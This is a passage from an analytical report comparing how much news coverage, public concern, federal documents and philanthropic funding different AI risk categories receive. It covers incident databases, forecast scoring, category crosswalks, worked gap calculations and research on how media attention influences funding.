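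Different sources probably explain some of this, since about two-thirds of the RiskNet reports came from a commercial collection of Chinese news. Classification errors may explain some of the rest, since the model that sorted the incidents had an average F1 score of only 0.37 across the subdomains, where 1 is perfect. Press coverage was also uneven. About 30% of the incidents in the database appeared in a single report, while one appeared in 151.

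The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does include harms that haven't happened. The OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, using data from a news service. One listed hazard is an open letter from July in which economists and technology leaders warned of mass job losses. Including warnings makes future risks visible but worsens the circularity, because counting reported warnings is very close to counting news coverage.

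Even a complete list of incidents would need weights, because the harms differ so much in size. In the AI Incident Database, the case of a man in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice counts as one entry, and so does a platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds.

Weighting by severity would require people to agree on how bad each incident was. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final, agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but this is weak evidence that the models rate severity well, because the reviewers had agreed so little.

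Incident records are most useful as a minimum estimate of harm. They establish that AI already causes a good deal of fraud, for example, and estimates of future harm should take that into account. They can't show that fraud is worse than job loss, or that the press covers either of them too much.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

In forecasting tournaments, people estimate the probability of precisely defined events. Some tournaments include "superforecasters", people who have predicted past events unusually well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. That single figure hides considerable disagreement, because specialists in a risk often give much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

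The study cites tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities is 21.5%, which is 61 times the top of that range. However, the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the panel's threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. No group answered both questions, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the definition and how much from the panel's pessimism.

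The study reports that its results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is weak reassurance, since by that standard a 21.5% chance agrees with a 3% chance. The platform question it cites, from the website Metaculus, is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The panel's thresholds were 1 million deaths and $100 billion in losses.

Neither the tournaments nor the platform provides estimates for each of the 24 risks on the MIT list. To cover them all, the Delphi researchers chose specialists, because they thought general forecasters wouldn't know enough to distinguish between so many technical risks. They accepted that the specialists' probabilities might be less accurate.

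### How far anyone can score them

Forecasts have one big advantage over statements of worry, which is that people can compare them with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose two forecasters agree on a definition of catastrophe, but Ana puts the chance at 21.5% and Ben puts it at 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens, Ana scores 0.046 and Ben scores almost zero. If one happens, Ana scores 0.62 and Ben scores 0.99.

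If no catastrophe happened, Ben's estimate would beat Ana's, but this would be only weak evidence that he was right, because Ana also thought a catastrophe probably wouldn't happen. She put the chance of getting through the period safely at 78.5% and he put it at 99.65%, so a safe outcome favours Ben by only 1.27 to 1. It would take ten independent questions of this kind, all without a catastrophe, to favour him by about 11 to 1. The panel's 24 estimates can't supply that many independent tests, because the risks overlap and many of them depend on how quickly the same AI systems improve.

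Some of the panel's estimates may be impossible to score. Deaths are fairly easy to count, but people could argue for years about whether "global breakdown of truth and trust", one of the study's examples of catastrophic harm, had happened. The estimates also depend on scenarios. If governments pass some new rules by 2030 but fewer than an expert imagined, neither scenario will have come true, and the expert can reasonably say that the forecast assumed different conditions.

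Shorter-term questions would be easier to score. Forecasters could predict next year's bank losses to voice-cloning fraud, for example, or the number of deaths in crashes involving self-driving cars. They should avoid predicting the number of incidents in a news-based database, since that depends partly on what journalists choose to cover. A good record on such questions would be a reason to trust someone's estimates for fraud or car crashes, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimates for events that have never happened.

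The disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is is large enough to outweigh every other factor in an estimate of severity. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as all of AI's other effects over the same period. It would then account for 96% of the expected harm if its probability were 21.5%, 26% if it were 0.35%, and 1% if it were 0.01%.

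## Matching the categories and calculating the gap

The gap between news coverage and resources doesn't depend on forecasts of catastrophe, but the choice of risk list can determine the result. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, socioeconomic and environmental harms appear in 37.4% of the American articles that report any harm from AI, more than any other domain. In their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues gave environmental risks their own category and found them in 1.86% of articles, fewer than any other category they reported. Someone could use these figures to argue either that the press covers AI's effect on the environment heavily or that it barely covers it. The samples cover different countries, but most of the difference surely arises because the first study groups data centres with layoffs and the second separates them.

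Government documents have the same problem. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* sorts 684 American federal documents into the 24 subdomains of the MIT list. By total mentions, socioeconomic and environmental harms rank first among the seven domains, with 629 of 2,628. But 518 of those mentions concern just two subdomains: competition between AI developers or states, and the failure of regulation to keep up with AI. The paper notes that both are more closely tied to the safety of AI systems than the rest of the domain is. Moving them to the AI system safety domain would leave socioeconomic and environmental harms with 111 mentions, dropping that domain from first place to last.

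Broad categories tend to rank highest, so researchers should choose their list of categories before they see any results. They should also repeat the calculation with another list, which might be just as reasonable.

### Translating labels into one list

News studies, pollsters and funders each describe risks in their own terms. To compare them, researchers need a *crosswalk*, a table that assigns every label to a category on a common list. Some labels are easy to assign and others fit two domains or none:

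| Source | Label | MIT domain | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Legal and rights-related risks | Discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security | Also includes copyright and tampering with evidence |
| News | Existential risks | AI system safety; malicious use | Covers both misaligned AI and nuclear war |
| Poll | AI hacking secure systems | Malicious use | Privacy and security covers attacks on AI systems, not attacks that use them |
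| Poll | Accuracy of online news | Misinformation; malicious use | Depends on whether someone spreads the falsehood deliberately |
| Poll | Human extinction | None | Names an outcome, not a cause |
| Grant | Human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools | Malicious use | The tools might help defenders as much as attackers |
| Grant | Operating expenses | None | Names no risk |

Matching categories by definition is safest, because even names and numbers from the same list can mislead. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, cyberattacks are subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* reverses the numbers, and its appendix swaps the two definitions, so each appears under the other's name. A page by the MIT AI Risk Initiative numbers environmental harm 3.2, which is the number for pollution of the information ecosystem.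 These errors don't affect totals for whole domains, but anyone who joined the datasets by subdomain number would compare news about fraud with laws about cyberattacks.

Ideally, two people would match the categories independently and publish their disagreements. Even if they agreed on the labels, they could still group them differently. Two members of Allaham's team sorted 1,060 harms with an agreement score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. They then combined mental health, over-reliance on AI and the loss of human creativity into a new category, "cognitive risks", and acknowledged that other groupings were possible.

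Pollsters also ask about some domains more than once, which complicates the comparison. In the October 2026 poll for ABC News, two of the five risks, job loss (65% saw a high risk) and inequality (54%), belong to the socioeconomic domain. Adding them together gives that domain 41% of the total and puts it first. Averaging them gives it 26%, behind hacking with 32%. Averaging is better here, because adding raises a domain's share just because the poll asked more questions about it. If respondents had to pick one risk, adding would be correct, since each person would be counted only once.

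The same poll had no questions about discrimination, privacy or misinformation. Those cells should stay blank, because a zero would mean nobody worries about these risks. A poll with so many blanks can't support a comparison across all seven domains.

### Grants that cover several risks

General-purpose grants don't fit any single risk, and funders' own labels may not help classify them. For example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used the label "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in its database for both training camps and a research organisation's operating expenses.

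Some grant labels are misleading. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to discuss how to reduce AI risks. The foundation filed the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Anyone relying on the labels would count the 2026 grant as spending on democracy. According to Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026), Packard also belongs to Humanity AI, the coalition behind the $500 million pledge. If Packard counts the 2026 grant towards that pledge, money for AI safety could end up in the total for jobs and democracy.

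Researchers can exclude general-purpose grants, split them equally among the risks, or split them according to the purpose the funder states. To see how much this matters, take the cautious 2026 figures from the funding estimates: $1,290 million for catastrophic risks and general AI safety, and $8 million from Humanity AI. The calculation below makes three assumptions:

- All of the $1,290 million is general-purpose, because the public totals don't separate it by risk.
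- All of the $8 million goes to socioeconomic harms.
- Under the stated-purpose rule, half of the $1,290 million goes to malicious use, which includes weapons and cyberattacks, and half to AI system safety.

The table shows each domain's share of American news coverage minus its share of this money, in percentage points.

| Domain | Exclude | Split equally | Split by stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
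| Discrimination and toxicity | +13.3 | −0.9 | +13.3 |
| Privacy and security | +9.5 | −4.7 | +9.5 |
| Misinformation | +12.9 | −1.3 | +12.9 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | +20.5 | +6.3 | −29.2 |
| Human-computer interaction | +6.0 | −8.2 | +6.0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | −75.4 | +9.8 | +24.0 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | +13.2 | −1.0 | −36.5 |

No domain's gap keeps the same sign under all three rules. Excluding general-purpose grants makes sense if they are a small part of the total and the remaining grants are representative. Here, excluding them discards 99% of the money and leaves only the $8 million, so socioeconomic harms appear to receive all the funding.

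An equal split gives each domain about a seventh of the money, so the gaps mostly show which domains get more or less than a seventh of the coverage. Each domain's share also depends on which categories researchers use. If they split the money equally among the 24 subdomains instead, AI system safety would receive a quarter of it, because six of the subdomains belong to that domain.

Splitting the general money by stated purpose seems best for these funders, most of whom say they want to prevent catastrophes. The half-and-half division is a guess, but the two large negative gaps remain negative if at least 21% of the general money goes to malicious use and at least 14% to AI system safety. The zeros for discrimination and privacy are less believable, since some general research probably helps with both.

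The most cautious approach is to leave the general money unassigned and calculate a range. Discrimination's share of the total could then be anywhere between 0% and 99%, so the public totals are almost useless for estimating spending on individual domains without a rule for assigning the general money.

### The formulas

The calculation converts the seven American prevalences into shares of news coverage, because they add up to 152%. It has to include all seven domains. The main text of the news study gives American figures for only five, which add up to 128.1%, and using those alone would raise the share for socioeconomic and environmental harms from 25% to 29%.

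If *s* is a risk's share of salience and *r* is its share of resources, four measures are useful:

gap = s − r

log ratio = ln(s ÷ r)

total distance = ½ × Σ|s − r|

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

The **gap** is the difference in percentage points between the share of salience and the share of resources. The **log ratio** measures the proportional difference, and is 0 if the shares are equal, +0.69 if the share of salience is twice the share of resources, and −0.69 if it is half. An ordinary ratio would be 2 and 0.5 in the last two cases, which makes an excess of attention look bigger than a proportionally equal shortage.

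The **total distance** is half the sum of the gaps, ignoring their signs. The sum is halved because it counts every mismatch twice, once where a share is too large and once where another is too small. The result is the percentage of resources that would have to move to another risk for the two sets of shares to match. Zero is a perfect match, and 100% means that all the resources go to risks with no coverage.

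The **rank correlation** compares only the order of the risks. Here *d* is the difference between a risk's two ranks and *n* is the number of risks. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It can be 1 even when the shares are very different, so it should accompany the total distance.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* uses a different formula to compare documents with expert ratings of how vulnerable each sector is. It converts the ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale, then subtracts the proportion of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to fraud, which converts to 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. The gap would close only if every document on fraud mentioned finance. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a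 sensible target and that the formula makes most gaps positive.

The paper then squares each sector's 24 gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps but removes their signs. A sector with too much coverage of one risk and too little of another can therefore get the same score as a sector with too little of both. The paper recommends using the scores only to rank sectors. Using shares that add up to 100% avoids both problems.

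### What to do with zeros

None of the 684 documents mentions AI welfare (the possible suffering or rights of AI systems), so calculating its log ratio would require dividing by zero. One solution is to combine AI welfare with related risks, as the seven-domain list does. Another is to add a small number to every count, but the result can depend heavily on the number chosen. Suppose AI welfare received 0.1% of news coverage. Adding half a mention to each of the 24 subdomains would make its share of coverage about 5 times its share of documents, while adding a twentieth of a mention would make it about 53 times. The plain gap would be about +0.1 percentage points either way.

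The federal study had a similar problem when it combined the number of documents with their level of detail. A sector with no detailed documents would have scored zero for coverage, however many documents mentioned it. The researchers therefore set a minimum of 0.1 for the detail score. Lowering this to 0.05 swapped healthcare and national security in the ranking but otherwise changed little. The same check is worth running in any analysis that adds a constant.

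Spending on some risks, such as AI-enabled fraud, is unknown rather than zero. Entering zero would make missing data look like a large gap.

### A worked example

Federal documents are a better resource column than grants for this purpose because researchers have already sorted them by risk. The calculation still needs several assumptions:

1. Documents are a fair proxy for government effort, even though many are only proposals and the paper itself says they mainly measure "documentary attention".
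2. Every mention of a subdomain counts equally. A document that mentions two subdomains in the same domain therefore counts twice, whereas a news article counts once per domain.
3. The two language models that sorted the articles and the documents interpreted the MIT categories in the same way.
4. The articles, from January 2022 to October 2024, are comparable with documents from January 2020 to January 2026.

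| Domain | Share of news coverage | Share of document mentions | Gap (percentage points) | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24.6% | 23.9% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 20.5% | 15.3% | +5.2 | +0.29 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 13.3% | 8.0% | +5.4 | +0.52 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 13.2% | 22.6% | −9.4 | −0.54 |
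| Misinformation | 12.9% | 5.0% | +7.8 | +0.94 |
| Privacy and security | 9.5% | 19.6% | −10.1 | −0.73 |
| Human-computer interaction | 6.0% | 5.6% | +0.5 | +0.08 |

The total distance is 19.5%, so about a fifth of the document mentions would have to move to another domain to match the news. The rank correlation of 0.54 is only weak evidence of a match, because with seven domains, about one random ordering in eight would match the news at least as well.

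Privacy and security has the largest gap in percentage points, mainly because 332 documents mention security flaws in AI systems, more than mention any other risk. Misinformation has the largest log ratio, because its share of coverage is about two and a half times its share of document mentions.

About 70% of the document mentions in the AI system safety domain concern unreliable systems or a lack of transparency. Only 38 documents mention AI pursuing its own goals. The result for this domain therefore doesn't mean that the government writes more than journalists do about losing control of AI.

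### Other ways of counting the documents

Some of these gaps depend heavily on how the documents are counted. The next table shows the gaps calculated in three other ways, with a range that allows for double counting.

| Domain | All mentions | Detailed coverage only | Without governance failure | Without governance failure or competition | Range for double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | +0.7 | +4.7 | +9.3 | +19.3 | −13.7 to +12.8 |
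| Malicious actors and misuse | +5.2 | +0.4 | +3.5 | +1.4 | −5.9 to +13.8 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | +5.4 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +3.4 | −1.6 to +9.9 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | −9.4 | −11.1 | −11.9 | −14.9 | −23.6 to +1.9 |
| Misinformation | +7.8 | +8.2 | +7.3 | +6.6 | +2.9 to +9.3 |
| Privacy and security | −10.1 | −5.7 | −12.4 | −15.0 | −25.8 to −4.1 |
| Human-computer interaction | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −4.8 to +2.8 |
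| **Total distance** | 19.5% | 16.9% | 24.5% | 30.8% | |
| **Rank correlation** | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.21 | −0.21 | |

"Detailed coverage" includes only documents that describe specific measures against a risk, typically in at least a paragraph. Of the 2,628 mentions, 796 meet this standard. The gap for malicious use nearly disappears when only these are counted, because documents that mention fraud, disinformation or weapons are more likely than average to describe measures against them.

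Removing governance failure is reasonable because the MIT AI Risk Initiative once warned that its language model had applied the term incorrectly. Removing competition as well leaves the harms that most people would call socioeconomic or environmental, such as job loss and data centres' energy use. The gap for these remaining harms grows from almost nothing to 19 percentage points, and the rank correlation turns negative.

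That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the news count may include stories about competition and failed regulation, which can't be removed using the published figures. But even if half of the socioeconomic and environmental articles were only about those two subjects, removing them would still leave a gap of about 9 points. The gap would close only if the share were about 83%, which seems very unlikely.

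The last column deals with documents that mention several subdomains of the same domain. The number of documents that mention misinformation at all must be between 91, the count for its larger subdomain, and 132, the sum of both. Its smallest possible share combines the lowest count for misinformation with the highest counts for the other domains:

91 ÷ (91 + 2,496) = 3.5%

Its largest possible share does the reverse:

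132 ÷ (132 + 1,189) = 10.0%

Since misinformation's share of coverage is 12.9%, its gap must be between +2.9 and +9.3 points. The true gap is probably well inside that range. Counting each document once per domain in the original data would remove the uncertainty.

Only the gaps for misinformation and for privacy and security keep the same sign throughout the table. The gap for AI system safety nearly does, since it is positive only near one end of the range.

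### A different list of risks

The six categories from the 27-country news study offer a test with another list. To translate the federal documents into these categories, the calculation below assigns 13 of the 24 MIT subdomains as follows:

- **Societal:** disinformation and surveillance, fraud, pollution of the information ecosystem, inequality and worse jobs, and the devaluation of human effort
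- **Legal and rights-related:** discrimination, unequal performance across groups, and privacy
- **Cognitive:** overreliance on AI and loss of human autonomy
- **Content safety:** toxic content
- **Existential:** AI pursuing its own goals
- **Environmental:** environmental harm

The last column adds one more subdomain, AI with dangerous capabilities, to the existential category.

| Category | Share of news coverage | Share of document mentions | Gap | Gap with dangerous capabilities added |
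|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 44.0% | 38.4% | +5.6 | +9.8 |
| Legal and rights-related | 28.6% | 35.6% | −7.0 | −3.1 |
| Cognitive | 12.3% | 14.6% | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| Content safety | 7.2% | 3.8% | +3.4 | +3.8 |
| Existential | 6.3% | 3.8% | +2.5 | −8.1 |
| Environmental | 1.6% | 3.8% | −2.2 | −1.8 |

Existential risks get either a larger share of attention than of documents or a much smaller one, depending on whether the dangerous capabilities subdomain is counted as existential. Either choice is defensible, because dangerous capabilities include the ability to develop weapons and to deceive people, which could contribute to human extinction but could also cause much less harm.

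The environmental result also differs from the earlier one. In this test, environmental harm has a larger share of documents than of coverage, whereas the combined socioeconomic and environmental domain has a slightly larger share of coverage than of documents. Because the news in this test comes from 27 countries, the comparison tests the list more than it measures American priorities. The list also has no category for security flaws in AI systems, the risk that federal documents mention most.

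Merging categories can also hide gaps. Combining privacy and security with malicious use on the MIT list would give a single "security" category a gap of −5.0, because the excess coverage of one cancels part of the shortage for the other. The total distance would fall from 19.5% to 14.3%. Merging can never increase the total distance, so a short list will usually make attention and resources look better matched than a long one. Distances calculated from lists of different lengths therefore aren't comparable.

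Changing the documents can affect the result as much as changing the list of categories. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* gives its highest average score, 1.04 out of 3, to alignment and control. In the federal result, by contrast, only 38 documents mention AI pursuing its own goals. The paper uses a broader category, and its 21 documents include AI companies' own safety policies, which may explain the apparent contrast.

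Two findings hold up fairly well across these tests. AI system safety had a smaller share of American news coverage in 2022–2024 than of federal documents, and probably than of AI safety funding. The only grant rule that gives a different result is exclusion, which leaves out nearly all the money. Misinformation had a larger share of coverage than of documents. It also had a larger share of coverage than of funding, except under an equal split, where the gap is only −1.3 points.

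The finding on privacy and security is less general because it depends on which resource is counted. The domain has much more than its share of federal documents but, if funders' stated purposes are a good guide, much less than its share of AI safety money. For socioeconomic harms, the document gap could be nearly zero or close to 20 points, depending on whether competition and governance failure belong in the domain.

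### Carrying errors through to the gap

Researchers can estimate sampling error by *resampling*. They draw 684 documents at random from the 684, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. They do the same with the articles, recalculate the gaps, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each gap gives its margin of error.

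Analysts should draw whole documents rather than individual mentions, because a document that mentions one risk often mentions others. For the news, drawing whole outlets would be better, because articles from the same outlet tend to resemble one another and Forbes alone supplied 10% of the American sample.

A rough calculation that treats every mention as independent gives margins of error of about 1 percentage point for misinformation and human-computer interaction, and 2 points for socioeconomic and environmental harms. The true margins are probably wider. Even with the narrower estimates, the gaps of +0.5 for human-computer interaction and +0.7 for socioeconomic and environmental harms are too small to tell apart from zero.

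Resampling doesn't detect sorting mistakes, because it draws the same mislabelled articles again. To account for these mistakes, researchers can recalculate the gap under the worst plausible errors. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.76 for human-computer interaction. The domain's gap would be about +4.0 points if all of GPT-4o's mistakes were missed cases, and about −1.8 if they were all false alarms. For misinformation, by contrast, about 64% of the 1,560 articles would have to be mislabelled to close the gap with the documents.

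The errors in the document column are harder to limit because the *MIT AI Governance Map* has not yet had a full validation study. The order of the most covered risks has already changed once, although the archive has grown only slightly. CSET listed lack of transparency third in the pilot, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative now lists it fifth. Until the validation is complete, it would be sensible to have people re-sort a random sample of the documents and to use the resulting error rates in the same way.

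### False gaps from different countries and years

Attention and resources can also appear mismatched because the data on them come from different countries. Replacing the American articles with the Indian ones from the same study, while keeping the American documents, doubles the gap for malicious use from +5.2 to +10.4 points. The gap grows only because the Indian outlets devoted a larger share of their coverage of AI harms to malicious use.

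The funding figures from Manifund also cover funders from several countries, including the Astralis Foundation, which concentrates on Asia and Europe. Comparing its grants with American headlines reveals little about whether its spending matches public attention in those regions. If researchers can't separate the grants by country, they should at least repeat the calculation with news from each major region.

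Differences in timing are just as much of a problem. The federal documents begin two years before the news articles and continue for more than a year after the last of them. Each document is also dated by its latest major step, such as proposal or enactment. One law took 664 days to get from proposal to enactment, so a document dated 2024 may reflect the concerns of 2022. Recording the date of each proposal would help more than limiting both datasets to the same months, though both would be improvements.

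One big story can remove a gap. If coverage of AI system safety alone had doubled since the break-in at Hugging Face, its gap with the existing documents would change from −9.4 to +0.8 points. The mismatch would appear to be over, but the calculation would compare news from late 2026 with documents that stop in January.

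## Whether attention and money influence each other

A gap between a risk's share of attention and its share of money may only reflect the time funding takes to follow attention. A newspaper can report an event the same day, while a government may have fixed its budget for the next four years. If fraud with cloned voices filled the news in 2026 and the money to fight it arrived in 2028, a comparison made in 2026 would show a large gap because it would miss the later funding.

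That explanation assumes that attention leads to money. Money can also lead to attention, because funders pay for campaigns and journalism. A dramatic event can also raise both. The evidence for each possibility comes mostly from other fields.

### From headlines to public concern

*Agenda-setting* is the idea that the news influences which issues people consider important, even when it doesn't change their opinions about them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested it in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on. They compared the answers with coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. The correlation between an issue's prominence in major stories and its importance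 to voters was 0.967.

This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the study's tables list only five main issues. McCombs and Shaw also pooled everyone's answers, so the result doesn't show that people who read more about crime worried more about crime. They acknowledged that a correlation can't prove influence, since editors and voters might both be reacting to the same events. But they thought this explanation unlikely, because most voters had no other way to follow national politics.

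People can learn about some AI risks from direct experience. An office worker, for example, may see an employer replace colleagues with software. Nobody has any direct experience of human extinction, so public concern about it probably depends much more on what people read and watch.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a problem rises and falls in a predictable way, whether or not the problem itself changes. He called this the "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces his description of its five stages:

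1. Experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed the problem.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the programmes and institutions created at the height of interest usually survive.

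Downs's own example was pollution. In 1965, 17% of Americans chose it as one of three problems that most needed the government's attention, and in 1970, 53% did, according to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*. By January 1996, only 12% named it among the problems that concerned them most, according to Resources' *Public opinion on the environment*. The 1996 question was different, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

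If an AI risk follows this cycle, its gap will be positive during the alarm, when attention exceeds resources, and turn negative once people lose interest but the new institutions remain. A negative gap could therefore mean that funders noticed a risk before the public did, or that the public noticed it and then lost interest.

Downs thought the cycle applied not to every problem but to those that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting in themselves. Discrimination by hiring software fits this description fairly well, but extinction doesn't, since it would affect everyone and isn't a dull subject.

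Downs based the issue-attention cycle on his own observations rather than on data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of it using 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation or replacement of an agency. For each of 12 policy areas, it compared the decade with the most changes with the decade in which the most people named that area as the country's most important problem. The two peaks fell in the same decade for seven areas. Government activity peaked a decade later in four areas and a decade earlier in one.

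Commerce is wrongly counted among the four areas in which government activity peaked in a later decade than public concern. In the paper's own figures, activity on commerce peaked in the 1930s, and the polls began only in 1935, so public concern couldn't have peaked in an earlier decade of the data. The government clearly followed the public in the other three areas: justice, education and the environment. In the seven areas where both peaked in the same decade, either could have moved first. Government activity stayed higher after a peak than it had been before, which supports Downs's claim that institutions outlast attention.

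### What the Olympics did to disaster relief

Research on disaster relief provides much stronger evidence that coverage affects government decisions. Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that coverage increases aid. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) avoided this problem by looking for factors that affect coverage but are unrelated to how much help the victims need.

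The study used two measures of how much other news was competing with a disaster for coverage. One was whether the Olympic Games were taking place. The other was "news pressure", the number of minutes that American evening news programmes gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. A moderate flood abroad is less likely to get on air when other news is plentiful.

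The study covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. About a tenth appeared on the evening news, and about a fifth received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes of the broadcast, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by about 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6.

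If other news affects relief only by displacing coverage of the disaster, dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives the effect of coverage. For news pressure, relief fell by 3 points and coverage by 4, which gives an effect of about 75 percentage points. Using both measures and controlling for deaths and other factors, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated 68 points. The margin of error is large, and the true effect could be as low as about 20 points.

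This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news in a quiet week but not in a busy one. An enormous earthquake will get relief anyway, and a small landslide probably won't get any. They concluded that, across all disasters, coverage raises the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points.

The events that distracted journalists might also have distracted officials. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore left out four Olympics that had caused political disputes, and the link between the Games and relief was just as strong. When they left out the busiest third of each year's news, the estimated effect of coverage on relief was similar but much more uncertain.

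The study measured whether a disaster received relief, not how much. Until 2002, the ambassador's declaration that started the process released at most $25,000, and officials could then approve more. *What determines foreign aid after a disaster?* (2005) describes earlier research in which each *New York Times* story was associated with over half a million dollars of extra American relief, after accounting for the size of the disaster and other factors. But this is only a correlation, and it has the problem that Eisensee and Strömberg designed their study to avoid.

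Headlines probably affect funding for AI risks less, and more slowly, than they affect disaster relief. An ambassador can declare a disaster within days, whereas Britain has already planned its AI Security Institute's budget for several years, and Coefficient Giving chooses problems by importance and neglectedness. News coverage could still affect close decisions, such as whether a legislature holds a hearing on chatbots and children. Researchers could test this by checking whether AI incidents that happen during elections or wars lead to fewer hearings and bills than similar incidents in weeks with little other news.

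### Funders who pay for attention

Spending produces some of the attention that AI risks receive. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at news organisations such as Bloomberg, the *Guardian* and NBC News and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists three funders of AI safety among Tarbell's donors: Coefficient Giving (under its old name), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

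OpenAI complained privately to NBC News that a story by one of these reporters mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell (Roush, 2025, *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*). Tarbell replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its donors and its fellows' work, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Even if the firewall works, paying for more AI reporters will probably produce more stories about AI, and the reporters' choice of subjects will affect which risks get covered.

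The Future of Life Institute also pays for publicity directly. In February 2026 it launched a campaign for AI regulation, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) calls it an $8 million advertising blitz, but the institute's announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), says only that the institute "could spend up to" that amount. The full $8 million would be more than the $7 million the institute gave in grants in 2025.

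The institute also pays for opinion polls. In October 2025 it released one alongside an open letter calling for a halt to the pursuit of superintelligence, and *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported both. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes another poll of 1,004 likely voters, taken ten days after the advertising campaign began. Polls like these can make news, and so raise the salience they are supposed to measure.

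AI companies also fund journalism, though the documented examples are not about risk. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay for four new local newsrooms run by the news company Axios. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) notes that Axios's chief executive had recently criticised media companies for "begging OpenAI and Google for money". OpenAI and Microsoft also gave $5 million in grants and $5 million in software credits to a programme for local newspapers. According to Axios's *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024), each of the first five recipients gets $500,000 to hire someone for two years for AI projects that help the business.

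The American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* describes another $5 million that OpenAI gave in 2023 to help non-profit newsrooms use AI. None of this shows that the newsrooms covered OpenAI more favourably. An editor might hesitate to criticise a major donor, or take care to prove their independence. The industry also funds politics directly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* mentions several super PACs (American groups that can raise unlimited money for political campaigns) set up to help elect legislators who are reluctant to regulate AI.

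Money spent on publicity makes the gap between attention and spending harder to calculate. A grant to Tarbell counts as spending on AI safety, and the resulting articles count as attention, so the same dollar adds to both. OpenAI's money for local news isn't meant to reduce a risk, so it can affect only attention. It would therefore make sense to list publicity separately from other spending and calculate the gap with and without it.

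Nobody knows how much attention this money buys, but the institute's campaign offers a way to find out. Because it began in only five states, researchers could compare changes in public concern there with changes elsewhere. They would need a poll that includes more people from those states, since a national sample of 1,000 would include only about 90, giving a margin of error of around 10 percentage points.

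### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

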